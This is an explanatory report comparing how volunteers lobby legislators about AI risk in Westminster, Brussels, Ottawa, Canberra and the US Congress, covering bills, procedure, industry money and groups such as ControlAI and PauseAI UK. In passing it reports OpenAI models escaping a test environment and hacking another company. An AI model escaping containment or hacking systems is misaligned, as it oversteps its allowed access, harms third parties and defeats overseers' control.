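# Constituent lobbying on AI risk: Westminster, Brussels, Ottawa and Canberra compared with the US Congress

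## How a voter's contact with a legislator can affect law

In constituent lobbying, voters try to persuade the legislators who represent the area where they live. These voters, called constituents, can write letters, ask for a meeting or brief the legislator's staff. Between 2024 and 2026, volunteers worried about advanced AI did all of this in Britain, the European Union, Canada, Australia and the United States. Many of them most fear superintelligence, which is AI that greatly exceeds human ability across most domains, because its makers might be unable to control it.

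A volunteer constituent has a vote in one place and usually approaches one legislator, perhaps once or twice a year, while a paid advocate works for an organisation, can approach any legislator, and can come back the following week with a redrafted clause. Campaigns often use both. ControlAI, a non-profit that warns of extinction from superintelligence, wrote a complete bill with help from parliamentary lawyers and took the draft to the British prime minister's office. On the web page with its *Campaign Statement*, the group offers the bill to any MP willing to champion it and asks members of the public to contact their own MP.

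### What campaigners ask for

The requests range from disclosure rules to a ban, and some AI companies support the milder ones. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in November 2026 that companies assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time), disclose serious incidents and submit to mandatory outside testing, as Stanton reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026). Amodei also wants a legal "speed limit" on the use of AI to build better AI. In July 2026, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in the US House. It would let the government order dangerous systems shut down, according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), on Lieu's office website. That September,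 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much stricter bill, which they summarise in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would ban the development of any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Other advanced development would pause until a new federal agency had rules in place, and offenders would face up to 20 years in prison. Supporters of a ban think Amodei's slowdown would still permit dangerous progress, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

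Some critics reject the premise. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose argument the Berkman Klein Center (2025) summarised, regard AI as a "normal" technology with large effects, comparable to electricity. ITIF (2026), a technology-policy think tank in Washington, called many of the gravest risks speculative. That word was harder to defend after July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, as the Labour MP Alex Sobel recounted in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, though the hack was far less serious than extinction. Other critics accept some of the danger but dispute the remedy. Marcus, in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), supported an AI agency and perhaps a temporary pause but opposed a permanent ban by one country alone. Mike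 Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China, as Qi noted in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026). Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) made the narrower complaint that the bill also forbids any system able to automate AI research, which its sponsors had said current models can do. Better drafting could meet that complaint, but not the worry about China, which applies to any ban that one country adopts alone.

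### Separated powers and parliamentary government

In the United States, voters elect the president and members of Congress separately, and a president who loses a vote in Congress stays in office. The Constitution also bars anyone from sitting in Congress while holding a federal executive post. The law professors Calabresi and Wexler explain in *Article I, Section 6* that the framers had seen British monarchs buy votes in the House of Commons with lucrative offices and wanted to prevent the same corruption. The framers did not foresee that members of Congress, shut out of the cabinet, would build strong committees that shadow the government departments. A member on the right committee therefore holds some power that the president did not give and cannot take away.

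Separate elections also make deadlock possible. The president can veto a bill that both chambers have passed, and only a two-thirds vote in each chamber overrides the veto. In January 2027 the Democrats take control of the House and the Senate while Donald Trump, a Republican who has dismissed calls for AI regulation, remains president. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the administration would veto any AI regulation Congress passed. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thought that Republicans had seen the consequences of inaction and might cooperate. If Cohen is right, a constituent who persuades a Republican legislator helps more than one who persuades another Democrat, because Democrats already have a majority but need Republican votes to override a veto.

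Britain, Canada and Australia have parliamentary government. Voters elect a legislator, and the party or coalition that commands a majority in the elected chamber supplies the ministers who run the government. The British prime minister and most other ministers are members of the House of Commons, according to the legal information site Law Wales. The Institute for Government's *Confidence motions and parliament* sets out the convention that they stay in office only while they keep the "confidence" of the Commons, which in practice means that they can win its important votes. In June 2026, for example, Keir Starmer conceded that he had lost the support of his party's MPs, according to ABC News' *How Keir Starmer will be replaced as UK prime minister* (2026). Andy Burnham then won the backing of 379 of the 401 Labour MPs and took over in July without a general election, because the leader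 of the majority party becomes prime minister, as Naharnet's *Why Britain is getting a new prime minister without a general election* (2026) explained.

Governing-party MPs can thus remove a prime minister if enough of them act together, but one MP acting alone is much weaker. A government can declare a vote a matter of confidence, and if it loses, the most likely result is a general election in which its own MPs may lose their seats. According to the Institute for Government, John Major used this threat in 1993 against rebels in his party who opposed part of the Maastricht Treaty. On ordinary business, parties tell their MPs how to vote, a practice called whipping. The prime minister also decides which MPs become ministers, so trading offices for loyalty, which the American framers outlawed, remains a normal part of British politics.

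Campaigns need to persuade different people in the two systems. An American campaign can win over a majority of members one by one and still lose to a veto. A British campaign that convinces ministers faces few further obstacles, because a government with a secure majority can usually pass its own bills. If it convinces only backbenchers (MPs who hold no government post and do not speak for the opposition), it still has to get past ministers.

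### The European Union's division of work

In nearly every field, only the European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), can propose laws. The Council of the EU, where national ministers meet, and the directly elected European Parliament then amend the proposal and must agree on the same text. Parliament can ask the Commission for a proposal, and the Commission may refuse but must explain why, according to the Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure*. A Member of the European Parliament (MEP) who leaves a meeting convinced that the EU should ban superintelligence therefore cannot introduce a bill to do so, unlike a British backbencher or an American senator.

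MEPs have more influence once a proposal exists. Parliament and the Council legislate as equals, and each can block a text. As the European Parliament's *The Ordinary Legislative Procedure* describes, a parliamentary committee appoints one of its members as rapporteur to draft Parliament's position and lead its talks with the other institutions, and the other political groups name "shadow" rapporteurs to follow the file. Much of the bargaining happens in trilogues, which are closed meetings between representatives of Parliament, the Council and the Commission. Parliament and the Council must then each formally approve the resulting text.

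A voter who waits to write until newspapers report a final vote is usually too late for an MEP to change the wording. The procedure allows three rounds, known as readings, but according to the Council of the EU, more than 85% of laws finish in the first reading or at the start of the second. An amendment needs only a simple majority of the votes cast at first reading, but at second reading it needs 361 of Parliament's 720 members, however many turn up.

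The voter's tie to an MEP is also looser, because most MEPs win their seats through party lists. But a European voter has a second route through national politics. The ministers who sit in the Council belong to national governments, and in most member states the government answers to a parliament whose members have their own constituents.

### Three steps from a meeting to a law

In all these systems a meeting can affect the law only if three things happen. The voter has to get a hearing, from the legislator or from someone whose advice the legislator takes. The hearing has to change the legislator's stance, which includes turning a silent sympathiser into someone willing to act. The new stance then has to change an outcome, so that something happens that would not have happened otherwise. The chance of the whole is the product of three probabilities:

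*P(effect) = P(hearing) × P(change of stance, given a hearing) × P(change of outcome, given the new stance)*

Suppose, for illustration, that a voter has a 90% chance of meeting a friendly local MP, that such a meeting changes the MP's stance one time in five, and that the new stance changes the law one time in a thousand. The chance that the voter's attempt changes the law is then 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.00018, or about 1 in 5,600. Guaranteeing the meeting would raise it only to 1 in 5,000. Now suppose that another legislator leads the negotiations on a relevant law. Voters can get a meeting only one time in ten, but the legislator's change of mind alters the text one time in twenty. If a meeting is still as likely to change the legislator's stance, the chance is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. The second meeting is nine times harder to get, but trying for it is more than five times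 as likely to change the law.

The formula helps show which of its three factors a piece of evidence bears on. A count of meetings held, for example, bears on the first factor but not the third. Nobody has measured these factors for AI campaigns. The formula also leaves out the possibility that a clumsy meeting will harden a legislator's opposition. Nor is the effect of a hundred meetings simply a hundred times the effect of one, because laws pass by majority and legislators persuade each other. Dozens of converts may change nothing until one more completes the majority. The formula also doesn't include the value of changing the law. A 1 in 5,000 chance of doing so can be worth an afternoon to someone who believes the law would prevent a catastrophe, but worth nothing to someone who shares ITIF's view of the risk.

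### Statements, parliamentary events and changes in the law

The third factor depends on which outcome is being measured. Campaigns on AI risk have sought public statements by legislators, events in parliament, and changes in the law or in government policy. Suppose the first two factors keep their invented values of 0.9 and 0.2, and a persuaded MP signs a public statement half the time, starts a parliamentary event one time in twenty, and changes the law one time in a thousand.

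| Outcome | Invented third factor | Chance that one attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement | 0.5 | 9%, or 1 in 11 |
| Parliamentary event | 0.05 | 0.9%, or 1 in 111 |
| Change in law or policy | 0.001 | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |

A legislator can easily make a public statement because it needs nobody's permission. ControlAI asks British politicians to support a statement that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and that the government should keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. Signing it does not commit a politician to any particular bill. Sobel put the number of supporters at over 125 in the summer of 2026. Not all of them can vote at Westminster, because the published list includes members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures as well as MPs and members of the House of Lords. Ministers can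 still see from the names that concern crosses party lines, and campaigners can see whom to approach for something more demanding.

Parliamentary events, such as questions to ministers, debates, amendments and bills, put an argument on the official record, and a question or debate can oblige the government to reply. Most bills from outside the government do no more than put the argument on record. In Britain, a legislator who is not a minister can introduce a private member's bill, as Sobel did in September 2026 with ControlAI's text. Such bills usually have little chance of becoming law and often serve to raise awareness, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026).

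An American bill that fails can also leave its sponsor with a text to narrow and a reason to try again. Cappelletti, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), wrote that the Sanders and Casar bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. Reason reported that by November, with a Democratic majority on its way, Casar was discussing a "skinny bill" aimed only at AI that improves itself, which he thought some Republicans might support.

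A change in law or policy is the outcome that binds companies or officials. It may be a statute, an amendment that survives into one, or a decision that ministers or a governor take without a legislative vote. In September 2026, Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed an executive order to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies. Letters from voters may have contributed, but Cappelletti observed that several possible candidates for the presidency in 2028, including Newsom, were hurrying out AI proposals in the same weeks. Nothing in the order would let anyone separate any effect of the letters from that of the presidential race.

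## What a single member of the US Congress can do about AI

Acting alone, a member of the US Congress can do more than most legislators in London, Brussels, Ottawa or Canberra, but can rarely get a bill enacted. By early December 2026, members had written several serious bills on frontier AI, and Congress had enacted none of them.

### What one member can start

Any representative or senator can introduce a bill. Members had introduced dozens on AI in the two chambers by September 2026 (Bullis 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The sponsor then asks colleagues to cosponsor the bill by publicly adding their names. Cosponsoring is easy and does not oblige anyone to vote for the bill, but a long list from both parties helps persuade leaders that it would pass. A constituent needs only one sentence to ask a member to cosponsor, and can check the public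 record a month later. Still, members introduce well over ten thousand bills in each two-year Congress, and only a few hundred become law.

Most bills go first to a committee, which may rewrite the text in a session called a markup. Committee members can propose amendments there, and a change of wording may win support from colleagues who would not sponsor a whole bill. In the House, the Energy and Commerce Committee handles much technology legislation, so voters whose representative sits on it have an advantage over other voters.

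Committee members also question witnesses at hearings. In early December 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, on whether he had really "counted every one" of the chips his company shipped to Megaspeed, a firm at the centre of allegations that Nvidia chips had reached China. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a briefing from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, predicted many more such hearings. Lying to Congress is a crime, so a precise question is harder to evade at a hearing than at a press conference. A single member usually cannot compel a witness to attend, because a subpoena needs the approval of the committee's chair or a majority of its members.

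Senators can also place a hold on a bill or nomination. The Senate does most routine business by unanimous consent, so a senator can stall either one by warning the party leader of an objection. The leader can get round the objection, but only by using scarce floor time. In 2023 Senator Tommy Tuberville delayed more than 400 military promotions for months over the Pentagon's abortion policy, then gave up without changing it. A senator worried about AI might get officials to answer questions about model testing by holding up a Commerce Department nominee, but could not create a law this way.

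To change the law, members often attach their text to a bill that Congress considers essential. They often choose the annual defence authorisation bill, because Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades. In March 2026, Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, was considering using it to limit AI in autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, according to an Axios story he republished (Senator Adam Schiff, 2026). In June, ahead of the defence debate, he introduced those limits as a separate bill, the HALO Act (*Schiff Introduces Comprehensive Legislation to Enact Commonsense Guardrails*, 2026).

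Opponents of regulation can use the same method. In 2025, Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill. Such bills can pass the Senate by a simple majority, but the Byrd rule lets senators challenge provisions that have little to do with the budget. The Senate Commerce Committee therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition of federal broadband funding, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* described. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, then broke with her party's negotiators and proposed an amendment to delete it, which the Senate adopted by 99 votes to 1. The margin suggests that the moratorium had already lost most of its support, but Blackburn's amendment forced the Senate to vote on it.

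### Why members attend to their own voters

American party leaders have few ways to punish a member who acts independently. Voters choose each party's candidate in a primary election, so the Speaker of the House cannot stop a disobedient member from standing again. Members also raise their own campaign money, so they do not have to rely on the party for it. Leaders can withhold attractive committee seats and some campaign help, but losing an election at home is a greater danger to a member. Turnout in primaries is usually low, so a few hundred organised local voters have more weight than in a general election.

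In June 2026 Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative from Massachusetts, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years, a step known as preemption. Earlier the same week, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI regulation, had launched advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

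The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the draft and introduced part of it in July as the FRONTIER Act. According to an account on Capitol Releases, they had narrowed preemption to the catastrophic risks the bill covered, and Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had opposed the draft, endorsed the result. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that many Democrats still disliked the preemption and that their leaders resented Trahan for going over their heads. The leaders had been unable to stop her. In November she released a new version that leaves states free to pass stronger laws. The advertisements, the expert objections and her own party all pushed for that change, so nobody can say how much Massachusetts voters contributed.

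Some constituents have influence because of where they work. Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that he had spent four years learning about AI from experts, companies and researchers, many of them in California, and had heard about the threat to humankind "for years". He thought some of his colleagues had not. A volunteer in a state without an AI industry may be the first person to raise the subject with a senator, but will probably know less about it than an engineer at an AI company.

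### Campaign money from the AI industry

Members who do not depend on their party for money are more exposed to money from elsewhere. Super PACs are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. One of them, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 to discourage AI regulation, with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It had spent $28.4 million by mid-October 2026, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). It spent more than a quarter of that, $8.2 million, opposing Alex Bores, a House candidate who had sponsored New York's AI safety law as a state legislator.

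Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, so the money did not put an opponent of regulation in that seat. It may have frightened candidates elsewhere, but that cannot be determined from spending totals. The group also spent $200,000 to support Nathaniel Moran, the Republican who co-leads the AI Kill Switch Act.

Supporters of AI safety rules also spent money. Tomorrow Together, a new super PAC, announced $4 million in spending, and Guardrails Alliance spent $1.2 million against candidates whom Leading the Future supported. Public First, which Anthropic backs, gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, a longtime advocate of AI safety laws in California. Hashim and Irwin concluded that the safety groups had become the major force, but Transformer openly favours stronger regulation, and these totals leave out the last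 weeks before the election.

A volunteer cannot match these sums but can give a threatened candidate evidence that local voters will reward a stand on AI.

Companies also supply lawmakers with draft legislation. In October, Anthropic was circulating a draft federal AI bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. A member with few technical staff may find a finished draft, whoever wrote it, more useful than a general plea for regulation.

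### The frontier AI bills of 2026

The main bipartisan proposal of the summer was the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July with Lori Trahan among its five original cosponsors. It would require independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Her November revision added a category of catastrophic risk for AI that improves itself, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford noted in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026). In December she was still talking to Obernolte, who had not joined the new version.

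Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and then a discussion draft. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to his announcement on Targeted News Service. Both bills, like the revised FRONTIER Act, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The Sanders and Casar ban goes much further and would put a new cabinet-level department in charge, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

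| Bill | Who leads it | What it would do | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan (Democrat) | Independent bodies evaluate models; no binding federal safety standards | New text released in November |
| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators work inside companies; models must meet federal standards | Discussion draft |
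| MONITOR Act | Schiff (Democrat) | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Introduced on 3 December |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Permanent ban on superintelligence; pause on other advanced development | Proposed in September; Casar discussing a narrower bill |

Hashim and colleagues considered the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three regulatory bills, partly because it addresses the pace of development. Under the bill, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it forbid fully automated AI research. Most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, a long wait for anyone who expects such research to begin in 2027.

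Whether federal law should preempt state AI laws is the hardest point for the parties to settle. None of the three bills overrides stronger state laws. The technology-policy analyst Adam Thierer argued in October that no national compromise was possible without preemption, and the industry group CCIA was still pressing for a single national rulebook in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). But Maloy, a Republican, praised the SAFE AI Act for leaving room for "Utah and other states", according to Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). At least one Republican thus wants federal rules without preemption, and constituents of other Republicans could usefully ask their own members to support the same.

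### From committee to the president's desk

House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That week the House was preparing to vote on protecting residents from the costs of data centres, but no vote on AI regulation was expected (St. George 2026, *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*). Eleven weeks later, Congress had stronger drafts but still no frontier AI law.

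The majority's leaders decide which bills the House debates, and the Senate majority leader largely sets the Senate's timetable. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes how even a pair of senators from opposite parties, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, had to press the leaders for a vote on their AI bill. House members can force a vote if 218 of them sign a discharge petition, as they did in November 2025 over the Justice Department's files on Jeffrey Epstein, against the Speaker's wishes. Such petitions seldom succeed, because members of the majority have to defy their own leaders in public.

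Most bills need more than a simple majority in the Senate, because opponents can keep a debate open (the filibuster) unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it. Negotiators therefore look for terms that both parties can accept. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), one Senate draft in September combined a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models with an override of state laws. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, controlled the timetable but still needed the votes. He was reportedly working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but in October they seemed a long way from a deal.

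Bills that have not passed expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so sponsors must reintroduce them and recruit cosponsors again. The new Democratic majorities will choose the committee chairs, who decide which bills get a markup. Maria Cantwell, due to lead the Senate Commerce Committee, has already called for "constant oversight" of frontier models. Democrats will still need Republican votes to end a filibuster or override a veto by Donald Trump. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes a September post in which he denounced a "SICK conspiracy" against AI.

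### White House action without a statute

Trump's administration has nevertheless moved faster than Congress. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that officials who had dismissed the national security risks of AI changed their approach after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, in April 2026. In June Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary government reviews of new frontier models. In October the White House created a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. At its first meeting the force commissioned a report on the dangers of AI in hacking, biology and loss of control, and assigned an official to set up incident reporting. By December it had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors.

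Hashim and colleagues wrote that the MONITOR Act's requirement of approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing. Putting the requirement in law matters because a president can drop a policy based on an executive order without asking Congress. Meanwhile, a member can question the officials involved and press them to publish the auditors' findings without a new law.

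### What ControlAI's briefings can explain

By March 2026, ControlAI (2026) had briefed more than 90 congressional offices, about one in six of the 535 belonging to voting members. Some briefings may have reached only staff, so the number of members who attended in person is unclear. More than 30,000 people in the United States and Britain had also used the group's online tools to send over 160,000 messages to their lawmakers.

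These figures measure access. ControlAI credits its work with two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in Canada, but its summary lists no American bill, amendment or hearing that followed from the briefings. The Sanders and Casar ban matches the group's main demand and appeared six months later. But OpenAI disclosed the July hack in between, and that gave legislators a reason to act whether or not anyone had briefed them.

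The influence of AI company employees is easier to trace, because Representative Whitesides presents the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a direct response to a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives. ControlAI could look for evidence of its own influence by comparing cosponsorships from the offices it briefed with those from offices it did not. Even a large difference might not be due to the briefings, because offices already worried about AI are more likely to accept one.

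## MP surgeries, letters and mass email campaigns in the UK

Meeting a legislator is easier in Britain than in most of the United States. An MP represents about 105,000 people, while a member of the US House represents about 760,000. British voters don't need anyone to introduce them to their MP, and the UK Parliament tells them that their MP is there to help even if they voted for somebody else.

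### How a voter reaches an MP

By convention, MPs deal only with people who live in their own constituency, according to a Parliament leaflet on the website of Community Links Bromley, a local charity. w4mp's *Everyday Tasks*, which offers guidance for MPs' staff, includes a standard letter for replying to everyone else. Volunteers should therefore include their full postal address in every message. The convention also limits how a campaign can use its supporters, since fifty volunteers in one London constituency can each ask to meet their own MP but not the MP for a neighbouring one.

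Constituents usually meet their MP at a surgery, a session where the MP sees people one at a time, normally in the constituency. UK Parliament's *Contact your MP* recommends looking for dates on the MP's website or asking the MP's office. A slot lasts 10 to 15 minutes. Many offices give the address only to people with an appointment, a precaution that became more common after the murder of the Conservative MP David Amess at his surgery in 2021.

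Most people come to a surgery with a personal problem, often about housing or immigration, and the MP's staff can start work on it the same week. A voter worried about superintelligence has no personal case for the staff to take up, so even a sympathetic conversation can easily end without any follow-up. It helps to arrive with one request the MP can carry out alone, such as signing an open letter or writing to a minister.

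UK Parliament's *What your MP can do for you* lists writing to a minister among the first steps an MP can take. The voter writes to the MP and asks for the government's view. The MP's office forwards the letter with a covering note, officials draft an answer, a minister signs it, and the MP passes it back. If the voter writes straight to the department, an official normally answers instead. An MP can forward a letter without endorsing it, so this can work even when the MP disagrees. The minister will usually just restate existing policy, but the voter then has a written position to question. If the minister promises legislation "in due course", for example, the voter can ask the MP to find out what the government is waiting for. If the MP's office does not reply, UK Parliament suggests phoning or making an appointment after about two weeks.

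Voters can also ask to see their MP at Westminster without an appointment. *Political – Speak to your MP at Parliament*, a guide by the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion, explains how. The voter goes in through the Cromwell Green entrance, allows up to 20 minutes for security, and fills in a "green card" at the information desk in Central Lobby, the hall between the two chambers. Staff then try to find the MP, who may come out to talk. An MP who is away will still learn that a constituent came. Green cards work only when the Commons is sitting, and an appointment is more reliable. UK Parliament forbids protest in Central Lobby and may ask visitors to cover clothes with political slogans.

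### What constituency service is worth to an MP

Members of the US Congress help their constituents partly because their seats depend on it. *The Personal Vote* (1987), by the political scientists Bruce Cain, John Ferejohn and Morris Fiorina, examined whether the same is true in Britain, using interviews with legislators and their staff in both countries and voter surveys from the late 1970s. A personal vote is one that candidates earn through their own qualities, work and record rather than through their party. Helping constituents won personal votes in both countries, but far fewer in Britain, where most people chose a party and accepted whichever candidate it put up.

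Later research also found modest effects. *The Impersonal Vote?* (1998), Brian Gaines's study of British elections from 1950 to 1992, found that sitting Conservative and Labour MPs had only a small advantage over new candidates. Andrew Eggers and Arthur Spirling (2017) found larger advantages in contests between Conservatives and Liberal Democrats than between Conservatives and Labour. They linked the difference to how strongly voters prefer one of the two leading parties to the other. These advantages are not purely a reward for helping constituents, because sitting MPs are also better known.

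A few hundred personal votes can save an MP in a very close seat. In other seats the party's national standing matters much more, and MPs whose party expels them usually lose the next election. A volunteer in Britain therefore has little electoral leverage over an MP.

MPs put a lot of work into surgeries for little electoral return, which Pippa Norris (1997) called a puzzle. They may do it partly because they consider it their duty, and because a backbencher sees results from a housing case more often than from a speech. Voters can therefore get a hearing without any electoral power, so a friendly hearing isn't a sign that the MP fears losing their votes.

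### PauseAI UK's campaigns

PauseAI UK wants a global pause on developing the most powerful AI. In spring 2025, only six people attended an online session where PauseAI supporters in London emailed their MPs. That August, the group published an open letter to the head of Google DeepMind. *Dear Sir Demis* (2025) accused the company of breaking a safety commitment by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without the promised transparency. Members emailed their MPs to ask for signatures, and 63 politicians signed.

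*One year of PauseAI UK* (2026) reports that Google released its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, a couple of months after the letter, and gave the government's AI Security Institute access before the release. The letter may have contributed to that decision, but the press was also putting pressure on Google, and Google may have planned to give access anyway.

In October the group screened a documentary in Parliament for two MPs, one peer and four or five staff. In December it helped to arrange a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where MPs do not vote on the subject under discussion. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened the debate (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The group believes that three MPs used its notes in their speeches. Mohamed later proposed one of the group's amendments to a cyber security bill, but Ben Lake, another of the three, did not.

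The liability campaign of June 2026 followed the usual route from an email to a meeting. PauseAI UK wanted a law making AI companies legally responsible when their models enable severe harm, such as a cyber attack on national infrastructure or a biological threat. The group reasoned that companies would take more care if they had to pay for the damage. This was a much milder request than a pause, and an MP could support it without believing that AI might cause human extinction.

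The organisers wrote an open letter to the prime minister and a policy briefing, then asked supporters to request a meeting with their MP at Parliament on Tuesday 23 June. Supporters could use an online "email builder" that identified their MP, suggested a text and sent the email in about a minute. Anyone whose MP had not replied could still come between 1pm and 4pm and fill in a green card.

Michelle Hutchinson, who lives in Oxford, had never written to or met her MP before she asked for the meeting described in *Possible mistake EAs are making and shout out to Pause AI UK* (Hutchinson, 2026). She wrote the account for fellow effective altruists ("EAs"), people who try to work out how to do the most good. Her MP agreed to meet on the day she requested. PauseAI UK explained which entrance to use and how such conversations usually go. Three constituents went in together, expecting about ten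 minutes, and talked for 45.

The MP had not yet read the open letter and did not promise to sign it. She seemed to agree that AI needed guard rails, though her concerns often differed from Hutchinson's, and she said she wanted to follow up. Hutchinson later added that the MP had signed. Hutchinson did not name the MP, but Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK thanked Hutchinson in a comment for speaking with Anneliese Dodds, a former Labour minister.

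Dodds already sympathised with the campaigners. In February 2026, after the chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of people on X, she had led 48 lawmakers in writing to the technology minister, Liz Kendall (Hersey, 2026, *Lawmakers call on UK tech minister to introduce AI legislation*). That letter, which TheyWorkForYou (2026) reproduces, asked for "strong AI regulation" to make products safe before launch. By mid-May ControlAI also listed Dodds among the supporters of its statement on superintelligence. The meeting therefore did not change her position, but it probably got her to make time to read and sign one more letter.

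The results of the rest of the day are harder to judge. Twelve people had registered on the event page about four weeks beforehand, but more or fewer may have come, and Hutchinson does not report how many other MPs met their constituents. She is also a single volunteer whose meeting went well, and people whose MP never appeared have less reason to write about it. The open letter was addressed to Keir Starmer, whom Andy Burnham replaced as prime minister within weeks.

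PauseAI UK also has too few volunteers to cover most constituencies. About 20 give more than three hours a month, and perhaps 100 reliably turn out when asked. Even if those 100 all lived in different constituencies, they would cover fewer than one in six of the UK's 650. The group aims to have 20 volunteers in each constituency, which would take 13,000 people.

### What mass emails yield

Emails can reach far more MPs. By September 2025, over 3,000 people had used ControlAI's *Write to your MP*, a page where people enter their postcode to send a message to their MP. By May 2026, the group's UK subscribers had sent more than 10,000 emails. An assessment by lgonza and a co-author, members of a volunteer group that collaborates with ControlAI, estimates that these emails led 5 to 10 politicians to support ControlAI's campaign statement.

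That works out to at least 1,000 to 2,000 emails per supporter, or about 17 to 33 hours of volunteers' time if each email took a minute. If the three Oxford constituents each spent five hours on preparation, travel and the meeting, they spent 15 hours on one signature. The time spent looks similar, but Dodds was a friendly MP, while the emails went to MPs of all kinds.

The estimate of 5 to 10 is weak. Some ControlAI staff founded the assessors' volunteer group, which the assessors declare as a conflict of interest. The assessors also relied partly on what ControlAI told them, and they do not explain how they decided that an email had caused a signature. A politician may hear from constituents, a colleague and ControlAI's staff within the same month. Ben Lake and the Conservative MP Desmond Swayne each signed both PauseAI UK's letter to DeepMind and ControlAI's statement, and either might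 have signed the second because of the first.

The true figure could also be higher than 10. Emails may persuade an MP to accept a briefing from ControlAI's staff, and if the MP then signs, the signature is attributed to the briefing. Ten, the top of the range, is only 8% of the 125 supporters that ControlAI had by then. The assessors think that emails do not explain most of its recruitment.

MPs' offices have reason to discount template messages. w4mp tells staff that they need not answer every letter or email, particularly a "round robin" sent to many or all MPs. When offices do answer, they commonly group identical emails and send everyone the same reply. The MP may then learn how many people wrote, but little about why. In surveys by the Congressional Management Foundation, American congressional staff have rated personal visits and individually written messages above form emails. These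 ratings are staff opinions about influence and do not show how legislators voted.

Daniel Bergan (2009) tested whether emails affect votes by randomly choosing which members of the New Hampshire House would receive them from supporters of a bill for smoke-free workplaces. Members who received the emails were substantially more likely to vote for the bill. The result may not carry over to the Commons, because a New Hampshire representative has only a few thousand constituents and almost no staff, and faces much weaker party discipline than an MP.

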